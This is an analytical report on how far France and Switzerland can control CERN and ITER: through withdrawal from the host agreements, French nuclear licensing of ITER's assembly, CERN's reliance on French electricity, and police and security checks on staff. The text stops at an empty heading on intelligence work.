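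Neither France nor Switzerland is known to have forced its way into CERN, seized its property or refused to recognize its immunity. That record proves little, because CERN gives its hosts few reasons to try. It has promised not to shelter fugitives and to help the authorities administer justice, and its Director-General has a duty to waive a staff member's immunity when the immunity obstructs justice and waiving it would not harm CERN's interests. Investigators can usually get what they want from CERN by asking. Disputes settled quietly would also leave little public trace.

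Either host can also end its agreement lawfully. Switzerland would first have to ask for changes and negotiate. If the talks failed, it could withdraw from the 1955 agreement with two years' notice, and the original French agreement had the same notice period. The convention between the two hosts would lapse on the day the withdrawal took effect. Withdrawal would also remove the basis for the Swiss judges' decision in Fougerolle. CERN plans its machines decades ahead and could not move its tunnels, so two years would be short notice.

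## How the French nuclear regulator can halt ITER

The French nuclear safety authority can stop work at ITER without anyone withdrawing from an agreement. The ITER Organization may not weld the reactor's chamber together until the authority consents, and in January 2022 the authority refused. It was then called ASN, and in 2025 France merged it with IRSN, the state's technical institute for nuclear safety, to form ASNR.

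### An immune organization with a French licence

Article 14 of the ITER Agreement requires the organization to observe French laws and regulations on public and occupational health and safety, nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, nuclear substances, the environment and protection from malicious acts. Outside these fields, it generally follows its own rules and international law.

A regulator would normally struggle to supervise a body with immunity. Grammatico-Vidal points out in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation* that an international organization's immunities are absolute unless it expressly waives them, and that domestic law cannot override them. Without a waiver, France could have written safety rules for ITER but would have had no right to enter the site and check that ITER was following them.

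Under the treaty, ITER's immunities do not limit its duty under Article 14. Article 12 provides for waiving an immunity that would obstruct justice, but the ITER Council must agree before the organization waives its own. An annex to the 2007 headquarters agreement between France and ITER set out how French safety inspectors would work on premises that are otherwise inviolable.

These inspectors can visit ITER without warning, but they agree the dates of CERN visits beforehand. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 30 juillet 2026* (2026) describes an unannounced visit to check how ITER deals with faults. The inspectors examined records on the vacuum and heating systems and walked round part of the building where ITER will handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. They found the work broadly satisfactory but made four requests, one about checks on welds, and gave ITER two months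 to reply.

ITER is also a nuclear operator under French law, which makes it legally responsible for the plant's safety. In its safety report for 2025, ITER (2026) states that it answers to the French government and ASNR for the reactor's design, manufacture, construction and operation. This responsibility covers components that members make abroad, so a steel reactor sector made in South Korea must meet French rules. According to Grammatico-Vidal, no other nuclear installation in France had an operator with international immunity.

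The members' choice of site therefore also determined which safety law would apply. Older fusion machines, such as JET in England and Tore Supra in France, came under industrial environmental law instead of nuclear law, and CERN has no operating licence. ITER will use far more tritium than most fusion experiments, which partly explains the stricter treatment. But Britain regulates fusion machines like other non-nuclear uses of radioactive material, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026). A host with such rules might have had fewer opportunities to stop construction.

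### From the application to the hold points

ITER applied for its construction licence in March 2010. *French Regulators Give ITER Go-Ahead* (2012) puts the file at nearly 6,000 pages. ASN, the environmental authorities and independent experts examined it, and a public enquiry ran from 15 June to 4 August 2011. The enquiry's commissioners gave a favourable opinion that September. The prime minister, Jean-Marc Ayrault, signed the decree of 9 November 2012, which authorized ITER to create "basic nuclear installation" no. 174. ITER was the first fusion machine to go through nuclear licensing.

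The decree allowed ITER to build the reactor, but not to decide for itself when each stage was safe to begin. On 12 November 2013 ASN adopted a resolution with detailed requirements, including hold points, which are stages of construction that may not begin until the regulator agrees. Under requirement 174-07, ITER has to submit specified evidence and wait for the regulator's agreement before assembling the tokamak inside the cryostat, a steel vacuum container about 30 metres high that surrounds the machine.

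In July 2014 ASN allowed ITER to pour the concrete for the part of the foundation slab that carries the tokamak. It also asked for a file showing that the equipment would not overload the slab. ITER fixed much of the building's strength before it had finished designing the equipment the slab would carry, which caused trouble eight years later.

### Seven reasons for a refusal

ITER asked ASN to release the assembly hold point on 1 February 2021 and expected a favourable answer within a year. On 25 January 2022 ASN's chairman, Bernard Doroszczuk, wrote that assembly could not begin. His letter, *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (ASN, 2022), gives seven technical reasons.

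Three of the regulator's concerns were about radiation. ITER planned to produce more neutrons over the reactor's life than the maximum it was required to design the plant for. Its radiation maps did not prove that it could limit people's exposure, partly because they did not properly account for neutrons gradually making surrounding materials radioactive. ITER had also reported large uncertainties about how much radioactive material an accident could release inside the plant. These uncertainties affected the control of dust, the ventilation and the systems that remove tritium from the air.

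Another three were about weight and strength:

- ITER had not finished designing the radiation shielding, which is heavy enough to affect how the building supports the tokamak.
- Its computer model of the building left out recent and planned changes in weight. The model also ignored known defects, such as places where the slab had lifted off the bearings that protect it from earthquakes.
- The model did not include an extreme earthquake or certain combinations of loads, such as heat together with the pressure from a complete release of helium.

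The remaining reason was a manufacturing fault. The first two sectors of the vacuum vessel, the tokamak's steel chamber, had the wrong dimensions. ASN could not be sure that ITER's methods for welding them together and inspecting the welds would work.

ITER could protect workers better from radiation by adding shielding, but this would put more weight on a slab that it had already built. Doroszczuk recognized that protecting workers and limiting the weight might conflict, and asked ITER to explain how it would resolve any conflict and how that would affect the reactor's operation. He recommended a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, before ITER applied again. He also urged ITER not to do anything to the misshapen sectors that would be hard to reverse.

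In World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*, ITER publicly described the exchange as a normal part of licensing, promised answers by the end of April and said the assembly schedule was so far unaffected. It interpreted the hold point as a ban on welding the first two sectors together, which it considered irreversible, but not on lowering them into the pit, and it lowered the first module in May 2022. The regulator mentioned modules in the pit in its later annual reports without objecting, so it seems to have accepted this narrower interpretation.

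### Repairs and a new plan

ITER did not weld the first module to anything. *Status of ITER* (Abreu and Pitts, 2026), by two ITER scientists, explains that the organization reconsidered the welding and found that the sectors' shape made it too difficult to do in the pit. Crews lifted the module back out of the pit in 2023.

The fault was small compared with the size of the parts. Each sector consists of four segments, and welding them together had distorted the edges where one sector meets the next. As a result, robotic welding tools might not have fitted into the joints between sectors. ITER repaired the edges by adding metal where there was too little and machining it away where there was too much. All four South Korean sectors and at least two of the five European ones needed this work.

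ITER found a second fault in 2022, which the regulator's letter had not mentioned. Corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields, the silver-coated panels that keep heat away from the superconducting magnets. According to Abreu and Pitts, the leaks would have made the fully assembled machine inoperable. ITER (2026) dates the repair programme for the vessel's shields from 2023 to July 2026.

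While the repairs continued, ITER rewrote its plan for the experiments. The new plan, presented in 2024, begins with a non-nuclear phase using ordinary hydrogen and then moves to deuterium. Two phases using deuterium and tritium, the fuel mix that produces the most fusion power, are to start from 2039. ITER also replaced beryllium with tungsten on the inner wall, which removed nearly all the risks of working with beryllium.

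The plan also divides the safety case, the evidence that the plant is safe, into stages. ITER had found that it could not prove the safety of the whole programme in advance, because some of the necessary knowledge would come only from early experiments. The first phase with tritium would therefore produce about 3 × 10²⁵ neutrons, 1% of the total in the reactor's specification. This makes ASN's objection about neutrons easier to meet at first, though ITER will have to address it again before the second phase.

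ASN wrote in its report on 2023 that it did not oppose staged licensing, and a year later called it suitable for an exploratory project. In both reports, ASN warned that choices ITER makes in an early phase might later prevent it from proving that the next phase is safe, and that the project would bear that risk. The members could pay for a complete reactor and then fail to get permission to use it at full power. Staged licensing also gives the regulator more occasions to say no, because the 2023 outline included another hold point after the first fusion experiments at reduced power.

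### The vessel exemption and the missing application

On 14 April 2026, ASNR agreed to exempt ITER's vacuum vessel from French rules on nuclear pressure equipment, which implement a European directive. The rules suit fission reactors, where high-pressure water puts the greatest strain on the vessel. In *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026), ASNR accepted that electromagnetic forces matter much more in ITER's vessel than the pressure of the cooling water in its double wall.

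The concession had taken just over thirteen months. ITER sent its request to the environment ministry in March 2025, and the ministry passed it to ASNR in June. ASNR's experts gave their opinion in December, and a two-week public consultation followed in the spring. Three of ASNR's commissioners then signed the decision.

The vessel remains under nuclear safety law, and ASNR attached conditions to the change. Within twelve months, ITER must list the safety requirements for each part of the vessel and include them in its answers on requirement 174-07. An approved outside body must check manufacture, installation and repairs. ITER must also set an acceptable flaw size for the welds between sectors, using a standard that rules out sudden fracture. Director-General Pietro Barabaschi said in ITER's announcement (ITER, 2026) that the change would help settle such limits and keep the project on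 time.

None of this released the hold point. In its report on 2025, ASNR noted that three of the nine sectors were in the pit and repeated that ITER needed its authorization before assembling the vessel. ITER planned to apply in 2026, and also to seek changes to the 2013 resolution. There is no public sign that it had filed the assembly application by early December 2026. In its report on the ITER Council's June meeting, ITER (2026) welcomed the exemption and the members' growing confidence in its approach to licensing, but announced no application. On 30 November, Voltgrid News found no timetable for the welding in the latest accounts from ITER and the trade press.

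The application will soon become urgent, because ITER plans to start welding once the last two modules are in place, expected in spring 2027. It has already hired a company to do the welding, and expects to resume fitting equipment inside the vessel in early 2029, once the sectors form a single chamber. ASN took almost a year to refuse the first application. If ASNR took as long over a new one filed at the end of 2026, it would answer several months after the last module reached the pit.

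ITER's managers believe that relations with the regulator have improved. Abreu and Pitts list the "recovery of trust" among the project's recent achievements, and an ITER manager makes the same claim in slides included in Agence ITER France's *Plénière d'ouverture* (2026). But ASNR found in its report on 2025 that ITER was not taking adequate account of the effects of its many technical changes, and that it needed to keep better records of its safety work. Similar weaknesses led to the refusal in 2022, so ITER cannot assume that the regulator's next decision will be favourable.

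### Delay from the regulator and delay from the parts

The faulty components explain most of the visible stoppage. When ASN refused, ITER had only one complete module, and the second needed several more months of work before anyone could weld the two together. By then ITER itself had decided that the edges needed repair. ASN's report on 2023 attributes the halt in tokamak work to the sectors and the thermal shields. ITER's staff and NEI Magazine give much the same account, so the explanation doesn't depend solely on a regulator that might prefer to blame the parts.

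The refusal may even have saved time. If ASN had given permission, ITER might have welded the first two sectors together before it understood the corrosion in the shields, and a welded module would have been much harder to remove. But the defective edges might have prevented the welding anyway.

Abreu and Pitts name difficulties with nuclear licensing as one reason for the delays that led to the new plan, along with the pandemic and the problems of making components for the first time. Six of ASN's seven reasons had nothing to do with the misshapen sectors, so perfect parts would not have secured the release. The repairs left ITER with nothing ready to weld for about three years, which hid any delay the regulator was causing. That will change in 2027. If all nine modules are then in the pit without permission to weld, the lost months will be due to licensing, whether because the regulator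 is slow or because the application is incomplete.

### Whether this is control by France

ASN used its power to stop ITER on a project that seven members were paying for, and nearly five years later ITER still has not welded the sectors together. The other members cannot vote to release a hold point. ITER can appeal a decision such as the one on the vessel to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, whereas CERN can go to arbitration. This is hard to reconcile with the treaty view that a host keeps no control. ASN acted within the treaty, however, because all seven members had accepted French licensing in Article 14 before construction began.

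It is less clear that the French government holds this power. ASNR is independent of ministers and has to base its decisions on safety law. A minister who wanted a concession from China or the United States could not order ASNR to keep the hold point in place, or promise its release in return. The 2022 letter contains detailed engineering objections that ITER's experts could check and answer, and nothing in it suggests a political purpose. France had also worked hard to bring ITER to Provence and had little to gain from an idle site. So although the refusal is good evidence that French institutions can stop the work, it is weak evidence that the government can use a stoppage to bargain.

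Ministers also have a role in licensing. The prime minister signed the decree that created the installation, and changes to its legal boundary need another decree. ASNR's *Avis no 2026-AV-021* (2026) concerns a draft decree that would bring drainage and wastewater equipment inside the boundary. The economy minister sent the draft to ASNR, which could only advise on it. A government might delay ITER by leaving such a decree unsigned, but a dispute over drainage would give it much less leverage than the assembly hold point.

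The regulator and ITER also depend on each other, which gives the dependence view some support. ITER needs permission to proceed, while ASNR is regulating a type of machine that nobody has licensed before and relies on ITER for much of the technical knowledge. ASNR has accepted a staged safety case and dropped a set of pressure rules, though the simplest explanation is that ITER had a good engineering argument in both cases. Either way, a regulator can stop the sectors from being joined but cannot make a member deliver a missing part or operate the finished reactor.

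France may influence the licence most by changing the law. Article 14 refers to the host's applicable laws without limiting them to those in force in 2006, so ITER presumably has to follow later French legislation too. Parliament can also reorganize the regulator, as the 2025 merger showed. European rules limit what Parliament can do, and the other ITER members would have warning of a hostile law, though they could not vote on it.

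## CERN's dependence on French electricity and the 2022 energy crisis

France licenses ITER's reactor but not CERN's accelerators, though nearly all the electricity that runs the accelerators comes through the French grid. In November 2022 CERN shut them down two weeks early after EDF, the French state-owned electricity company, asked it to. How strongly this supports the control view depends on whether CERN could have refused.

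### The French line and the Swiss back-up

RTE, the French grid operator, supplies CERN through a dedicated 400,000-volt line that feeds two substations on the French side of the site. CERN distributes the power at lower voltages to its campuses and to points around the LHC. *Automatic Reconfiguration of CERN 18 kV Electrical Distribution* (Letra Simoes, Infante and Marin) gives the capacity of the French supply as 210 megawatts.

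The Swiss connection is much smaller. According to CERN (2011), Geneva's public utility, SIG, can provide 60 megawatts in an emergency, enough to run the laboratory without its accelerators. If the French supply fails, the network switches automatically to the Swiss supply, and the accelerators stop until French power returns. If both fail, diesel generators can power the safety systems, the control centre and part of the data centre for up to two days on fuel stored at the site.

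CERN draws about 185 megawatts when all its accelerators are running, including about 100 for the LHC, according to Physics World's *CERN slashes experiment time next year by 20% as energy costs bite* (2022). It used 1,290 gigawatt-hours in 2024 and needs about 560 in a year of long shutdown.

CERN buys most of its energy from French companies. *The Global Value Chains of CERN Procurement* (Streicher and Gabelberger, 2025), a study CERN commissioned from the Austrian institute WIFO, sorts CERN's orders from 1999 to 2024 by product and country. Electricity and other energy made up 8.7% of the total, with French suppliers accounting for 7.7 percentage points and Swiss suppliers for the remaining 1.0. Energy was about a quarter of everything CERN bought from France. Its share of all orders varied from 3% to 19% a year and was lowest when CERN was spending heavily on construction.

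### What CERN switches off first

In September 2022 CERN's engineers planned how to reduce consumption if power ran short. Their slides, *Preparation electrical blackout* (2022), start from a normal load of about 180 megawatts.

| Step | Power saved | Time to carry out | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Proton Synchrotron on standby | 35–45 MW | 2 hours | 4–5 hours |
| Two smaller accelerators on standby as well | 40–50 MW | 2 hours | 5–8 hours |
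| LHC on standby as well, detectors still on | 70–90 MW | 2 hours | 12–16 hours |
| Full winter stop | About 100 MW | 2 hours for most of it, 10–14 days for the rest | The following spring |

CERN could keep up any of the first three steps for three hours at a time. During the winter stop, it would still use about 60 megawatts. Turning down the plants that keep the magnets cold would save only another 10 megawatts and would require one to three extra weeks of tests in the spring.

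CERN would therefore lose less than a day of physics if its power were cut for an afternoon, but weeks if the cut let the magnets warm up. A host state that wanted to pressure CERN could choose how much damage to do, at least if it gave the operators a few hours' warning.

### Order, contract or offer

France was short of power in the autumn of 2022 because 32 of its 56 nuclear reactors were down for maintenance or repairs, as Popular Science's *Europe's energy crisis could shut down the Large Hadron Collider* reported. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also driven up energy prices across Europe. Serge Claudet, who chaired CERN's energy management panel, said CERN's problem that autumn was the availability of electricity, not its price.

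In September Claudet described a plan to idle most of the accelerators at times of peak demand while keeping the LHC running. The Independent's *Energy crisis could cause CERN accelerators to shut down* quotes Claudet describing this as stopping "voluntarily" and saying that CERN had to be sure the countries paying for its research supported it.

By the end of the month, CERN had expanded the plan, announcing that the winter stop would begin on 28 November, two weeks early, and that it would run the accelerators 20% less in 2023. CERN presented both measures as part of its social responsibility during the energy crisis. The CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Ninth Session of the Council* (2022) adds that CERN scheduled the early stop "following a request by the electricity supplier, EDF".

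The same summary does not mention a request for the 2023 cut. CERN's management presented the planned cut during a discussion of how to protect the budget from energy prices. The CERN Council's *Session timetable* (2022) lists an item on "descoping" the scientific programme to reduce electricity consumption and its effect on the budget.

CERN had a strong financial motive to cut its electricity use. Gianotti, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *Highlights of the September Council week and other news*, told staff that the market price for 2023 had risen above €1,100 per megawatt-hour, from €90 in 2022. CERN expected the 2023 cut to save 70 gigawatt-hours, which would have cost about €77 million at that price. Prices were changing too fast for this estimate to be reliable, but it explains why CERN's managers would propose a cut without pressure from France.

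A contract probably did not require either measure. On 2 November CERN signed an agreement under which EDF could ask it, with two days' notice, to reduce consumption for three to six hours once a day. CERN said it would "endeavour to accept" up to three such requests a week. It had announced the early stop a month before signing, and the agreement covered only the weeks until the stop began.

However, the engineers' slides from September describe load shedding (deliberate cuts in customers' consumption to keep the grid in balance) as "required by EDF" with a few hours' notice, so EDF may have had stronger rights under the main supply contract than it used.

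CERN's own accounts suggest that it accepted a request from EDF in 2022 and made an offer itself for 2023. None of them mentions an order from the French government.

However, CERN had reason to fear what might happen if it refused. In November it warned staff that EDF's supply could be cut off at short notice "if circumstances in France so require", and that this had happened before. EDF sold power and arranged reductions with its customers. If that failed to keep the system in balance, RTE would have to use its own emergency measures, including load shedding, according to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*. It was much better for CERN to plan a stop in late November than to have to stop unexpectedly in the middle of a run.

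The episode therefore supports the control view on one point, that France can physically stop CERN's accelerators. CERN's immunities did not protect it from a shortage, because nobody had to enter the site or seize anything. But the episode is weak evidence that France can use electricity to make CERN do what it wants. EDF was negotiating reductions with many customers that winter, and there is no sign that anyone in France wanted anything from CERN except lower consumption.

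The dependence view explains CERN's behaviour better than EDF's. CERN had good reason to stay on friendly terms with its supplier. EDF paid CERN a bonus of about €120,000 a month for predicting its consumption accurately, so it valued CERN as a well-organized customer. But CERN uses only about 0.3% as much electricity as EDF's reactors normally produce, so EDF could lose that business without much trouble.

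### Who paid for the reductions

The early stop saved about 35 gigawatt-hours, roughly equivalent to using 100 megawatts less for two weeks. CERN postponed that year's run of collisions between lead nuclei to 2023. Mike Lamont, CERN's director for accelerators and technology, told Physics World that the 2023 cut would mean less data from the LHC and that precise study of the Higgs boson would "take a hit", though Lamont considered the loss relatively moderate.

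CERN had said it would reconsider the 2023 plans if conditions improved, but it went ahead with the cut and extended the next winter stop from 15 to 19 weeks. Its consumption fell to 1,096 gigawatt-hours in 2023, partly because of the cut and partly because a technical fault stopped the LHC for a month.

The higher prices affected CERN's funders and staff. The CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Tenth Session of the Council* (2022) records an increase of 14.99% in the cost index for materials, which includes electricity. CERN's overall index rose by 8.87%, but its rules limited the matching increase in members' contributions to 2%. The member states disagreed about paying more, so the Council put off that decision. It approved a "crisis levy" of 2.5% on staff salaries for 2023, with five extra days of leave in return. Scientists from every member state also lost some data because of the shortage,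 which began largely in French power stations.

### ARENH and what its end changed

CERN would have been in much greater financial difficulty without a French scheme called ARENH (regulated access to historic nuclear electricity). From July 2011 to December 2025, EDF had to offer rival suppliers up to 100 terawatt-hours a year, about a quarter of its nuclear output, at a fixed price. France created the scheme to encourage competition, according to World Nuclear News' *Agreement on post-ARENH nuclear electricity pricing*.

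CERN bought its electricity directly from EDF, but its contract, which ran until 2025, gave it the same tariff (€42 per megawatt-hour in 2022) for about 70% of its supply. It paid market prices for the rest. Buying all the electricity for a normal running year at the price forecast for 2023 would have cost about €1.4 billion, roughly CERN's entire annual revenue.

ARENH was a valuable advantage of being supplied from France, although the French government had not designed it for CERN and other large consumers in France also benefited. French law determined when it would end. CERN's managers anticipated this, and by October 2022 they had begun discussing a possible replacement with the European Commission and were working on a long-term purchasing strategy.

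ARENH ended on 31 December 2025. CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025* states that this "forced" the organization to change how it buys electricity, because it had lost predictable prices and some security of supply. The French government and EDF had agreed that nuclear electricity would sell for an average of €70 per megawatt-hour after ARENH. If CERN paid that price for the share it used to buy under ARENH, its electricity for a running year would cost about €25 million more than at the 2022 tariff.

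EDF also offers contracts of 10 or 15 years in which a customer receives a share of its reactors' output and bears part of the costs and risks. CERN is easily large enough to qualify but has not announced such a contract. It has chosen to buy some solar power and to put most of the rest out to tender.

### Solar plants in the south of France

In 2024 CERN signed three 15-year agreements to buy the output of new solar plants in southern France. Together they should supply 140 gigawatt-hours a year, about 10% of what CERN uses when the accelerators are running and about a quarter during a long shutdown. CERN's promise to buy the electricity allowed the developers to finance the plants, according to Kahle's *CERN signs long-term solar power agreements*.

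Voltalia, the developer, announced in May 2026 that the first two plants contracted to CERN, Terres Salées and Séranon, were in service (*Commissioning of three solar power plants in southern France*, 2026). Together they produce 34.3 gigawatt-hours a year, less than 3% of CERN's consumption in 2024. Most of the promised solar power will come from the third and much larger project, in the Lozère department, which should start by mid-2027.

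These agreements protect CERN from some price changes, but they do not reduce its dependence on the French grid. *Energy activities at CERN* (Sapountzoglou, 2025) explains that the solar plants had to be in France because CERN draws its supply from there. Their electricity reaches the laboratory through RTE's network, so an interruption on the 400,000-volt line would cut off the solar power too. CERN considered putting panels on its roofs and car parks, but found they could meet only about 1% of its needs.

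CERN held a tender to secure its main electricity supply for 2027 and 2028. Both are shutdown years with fairly steady consumption, so CERN did not ask bidders to cover large swings in demand. It hoped this would attract more competition. Under the "block + spot" contract, CERN will buy a fixed quantity at a price agreed in advance and pay the market price for the rest. In December 2025 it hired a company to combine the output of Terres Salées and Séranon with this main supply.

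### Replacing the supplier and replacing the grid

CERN could replace EDF as its supplier fairly quickly, because its full procedure for large purchases takes nine months on average and a new supplier could use the existing line. Switching suppliers would protect CERN if EDF demanded an excessive price, but not if RTE disconnected the site.

Replacing the French grid would be much harder. The Swiss back-up can carry only about a third of the load when all the accelerators are running, and CERN could not make up the rest just by signing a contract with a Swiss power company. In Sapountzoglou's network diagram, the high-voltage lines from Switzerland meet the French ones at Bois-Tollot, an RTE substation next to CERN's own. Swiss electricity bought for the accelerators would therefore still pass through equipment that a French company operates.

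To run its machines without France, CERN would need a new high-voltage connection entirely on Swiss territory. According to CERN, its second French substation took more than four years, even though RTE only had to add a connection at Bois-Tollot. A Swiss connection would also need a route, permits and probably reinforcement of the local grid, so it would likely take at least four years. CERN would then have to find a Swiss supplier for more than a terawatt-hour a year. In 2022, it feared that Switzerland might run short of electricity at the same time as France.

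CERN depends least on French electricity during the present long shutdown. It uses 560 gigawatt-hours a year, or about 64 megawatts on average, which is close to what Switzerland can provide in an emergency. If the French supply were cut before 2030, work on the accelerators would be disrupted, but CERN would not lose any LHC collisions. After the upgraded collider starts, annual consumption could rise to 1.5 terawatt-hours, the limit CERN has set itself, and the Swiss back-up would cover a smaller share of its needs than it did in 2022.

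## Host-state police and intelligence reach over laboratory personnel

CERN and ITER depend on their hosts to keep their staff as well as for electricity. The scientists and engineers who run the machines live in ordinary French and Swiss towns, and many of the foreigners among them need a host government's permission to stay. French police need the Director-General's consent to enter CERN's buildings, but not to arrest a physicist at home.

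### Immunity for official acts

Article 16 of the Swiss Federal Council's 1955 agreement gives CERN's officials and experts immunity from the Swiss courts for anything they do, say or write in the course of their duties. This would prevent a contractor from suing an engineer personally over a design decision, for example, but not a neighbour from suing over a property boundary. The inviolability of CERN's premises does not extend to the homes of ordinary staff.

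Most staff can also be arrested. Article 14 protects member states' delegates from arrest and detention while they are on CERN business, but Article 16, which covers staff, mentions immunity only from the courts. The Director-General and certain senior officials have broader protection, like that of senior staff at other international organizations in Switzerland. Under Article 22, the immunities exist to keep CERN working freely and its staff independent, not to benefit them personally, so the Director-General must sometimes waive an official's immunity in the interests of justice. Only the Council can waive the Director-General's immunity.

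Staff have similar protection in the member states that joined CERN's 2004 protocol. There, immunity for official acts continues after staff leave the job but does not cover motoring offences.

Swiss citizens at CERN also remain liable for military service under Article 18, except for a short list of people whom the Director-General and the government agree to exempt because of their jobs. If Switzerland mobilized its army, the Director-General could ask the government to defer other staff members' call-ups, but the government could refuse. Foreign officials are exempt from Swiss national service, and in an international crisis they and their families get the same help returning home as diplomats. Switzerland could therefore lawfully take some of its own citizens away from the laboratory but could not lawfully keep foreign officials there. These rules make it harder for a host to run the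 machines alone and give some support to the dependence view.

Most of the scientists who use CERN do not work for it. According to Gröniger-Voss, CERN employs its staff mainly to build and operate its facilities, while home institutes pay the associated scientists who come to do experiments. By 2007, CERN had more than 8,000 of these visitors.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Echange de lettres du 11 juin 1955* (1955) limited the term "official", for tax and immigration purposes, to foreigners who worked full-time for CERN on contracts of at least a year. Visiting scientists could have the same privileges if they came to Switzerland only for CERN and spent more than half their time at its Geneva laboratories for at least six months in twelve. The letters did not settle whether visitors also had immunity from the courts. The 1955 agreement gives this immunity to "experts" too, but does not define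 the term. According to CERN, anyone who holds a residence card from either host state now has immunity in practice for official acts.

### Residence cards and what CERN can do about a refusal

The Swiss foreign ministry issues a *carte de légitimation* to CERN personnel, and the French foreign ministry issues a special residence permit or a certificate of functions. Applicants must normally work at CERN for more than half their time, on a contract longer than three months. Non-European scientists who come less often or for shorter periods need a *convention d'accueil* (hosting agreement) instead, according to CERN's *Stay in the Host-States*.

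Many people need documents from both governments. Foreign staff who live in France also hold a Swiss card, and staff who live in Switzerland must apply for a French certificate. CERN's *French cards* gives a waiting time of six to eight weeks for the French documents. CERN collects and checks the applications, but the ministries decide. Holders must return the cards when their contracts end.

Article 12 of the 1955 agreement obliges Switzerland to help anyone CERN calls to Geneva enter, stay in and leave the country, whatever their nationality, and exempts these people from the usual controls on foreigners. If Switzerland refused someone a card without good reason, it would therefore probably breach the agreement, though it could still cite the agreement's security exception.

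The 1955 agreement has no special procedure for a refused card. CERN could raise the case in its regular contacts with the host and, if that failed, go to arbitration. Few physicists on a two-year contract could wait for the result. Because CERN has two hosts, someone whom France refused might be able to live in Switzerland, but either government can make a foreign employee's life difficult.

In May 2020, CERN warned in its guide that the French authorities were issuing no visas because of the pandemic, and in June it announced that they were accepting applications again. France also extended expiring residence permits by six months. A host can therefore interrupt the supply of foreign staff through a general measure unrelated to the laboratory, but this is not evidence that France or Switzerland has used cards to put pressure on CERN.

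### The arrest of Adlène Hicheur

On 8 October 2009 French police arrested Adlène Hicheur, a French-Algerian physicist who worked on the Large Hadron Collider, in Vienne, his home town in south-eastern France. Dacey's *Particle physicist sentenced for terror plot* identifies him as a postdoctoral researcher at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. He was not a CERN employee.

Police had been intercepting Hicheur's email. According to court documents cited in GlobalPost's *French CERN scientist jailed for plotting terror attacks*, he and a member of al-Qaeda's North African branch, both using pseudonyms, discussed "military and political targets" in Europe, including a French army barracks in the Alps. The prosecution's main evidence was about 35 emails between Hicheur and a man named Mustapha Debchi. International Business Times' *Franco-Algerian Physicist Jailed For Plotting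 Terrorist Attacks* reported that investigators also found a large amount of Islamist militant literature at Hicheur's parents' home.

Hicheur spent more than two years in prison before his trial. Eighteen physicists and Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate, sent the French Physical Society a letter of concern about his case in November 2010, as Dacey reported. Swiss authorities closed their own investigation that autumn after finding no evidence of wrongdoing. French investigators extended his detention at about the same time, according to Physics Today's *Physicist still in French prison after two years* (2011).

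The trial opened in Paris in late March 2012. Hicheur told the court he had been going through a "turbulent" period when he wrote the emails, and denied intending to carry out an attack. On 4 May the judges convicted him of criminal association with a view to plotting terrorist attacks, an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. They sentenced him to five years, one of them suspended, as PanARMENIAN.Net's *“Big Bang” scientist given 5 years in jail for terror plot* (2012) reported from an AFP dispatch.

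His defenders argued that he had explored ideas on jihadist websites but taken no concrete step towards violence, and they blamed overzealous anti-terrorism laws. His lawyer, Patrick Baudouin, called the verdict a judicial scandal. Baudouin also said this appeared to be the first conviction based only on internet activity among hundreds for criminal association over three decades, according to a New York Times report quoted in TheBlaze's *CERN scientist sentenced to four years in prison* (2012).

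CERN is not known to have claimed immunity for Hicheur, and its grounds would have been weak. He worked for another institution, the police arrested him away from the site, and the charges concerned private correspondence.

The case shows that CERN's legal protections do not prevent a host from detaining a scientist who works there, even when the other host has found nothing against that person. But it gives only limited support to the control view, because France was pursuing a suspected terrorist and is not known to have asked CERN for anything. France could also have arrested a French citizen in a French town if CERN had been in Denmark. Hosting matters more for foreign scientists, because it brings thousands of them to live where French and Swiss police have authority.

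### Background checks at ITER

At ITER, the French state can investigate people before they enter the site. *ITER Site access Procedure* (Peaucelle and Rouxel, 2018) states that anyone who asks for access "may be subject to a background check" by French authorities under Article L.1332-2-1 of the Defence Code. Depending on the result, the person may face special conditions or be refused access. *Internal Regulations* (Frentz, 2020) repeats the rule. Neither document indicates how often the authorities run these checks or how many people have failed one.

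Article L.1332-2-1 covers sites whose loss would seriously harm France's economy, defence or security. The Conseil d'État (2022) explained how the article worked in a case about EDF's nuclear power station at Saint-Alban. The operator decides who may enter, and may first ask the opinion of the prefect, the state's representative in the department. The prefect can order an inquiry that includes a search of government databases. The operator must tell the person seeking entry that the inquiry is taking place.

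Someone who is refused access must appeal to the responsible minister before going to court. The minister has two months to answer, and silence counts as a rejection. The minister's decision replaces the operator's, and the administrative courts can then review it. The courts must decide for themselves whether the person's characteristics are incompatible with access. In the Saint-Alban case, the Conseil d'État overturned an appeal court's ruling because that court had asked only whether the minister had made an obvious mistake.

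The worker in that case still lost. He was a fitter who had worked at the power station since February 2016. His employer asked to renew his access that July, and EDF refused in November. Intelligence notes described him as a Salafist in contact with several people the authorities had flagged for radicalization, and the judges considered this enough to justify the refusal. The refusal did not depend on a criminal conviction, and the final judgment came almost six years later.

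If the same rules apply at ITER, as its access procedure implies, the ITER Organization formally decides whom to admit. It can also refuse or withdraw access for its own reasons, and it would probably not admit someone French officials had described as a security risk. An applicant could challenge the minister's decision without suing ITER, so the organization's immunity might not prevent a hearing. It is less clear whether a French minister or judge could make ITER admit someone it wanted to keep out.

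France has since centralized this work. A witness told a 2018 hearing of the Assemblée nationale that there had been no single rule for access inquiries before July 2017, when CoSSeN, a specialized nuclear security command, began work. CoSSeN's director proposed changing the regulation on access opinions in 2018, according to the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (2018), so the prefect's role at nuclear sites may have changed.

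The checks give France more influence over who works at ITER than the card system gives it at CERN. The other members accepted this in Article 14 of the ITER Agreement, which covers protection from malicious acts. Contractors are more exposed than ITER's own staff. According to Frentz, non-staff workers cannot rely on ITER's immunities, and companies that bring in workers from abroad must follow French visa and work permit rules.

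### Intelligence work

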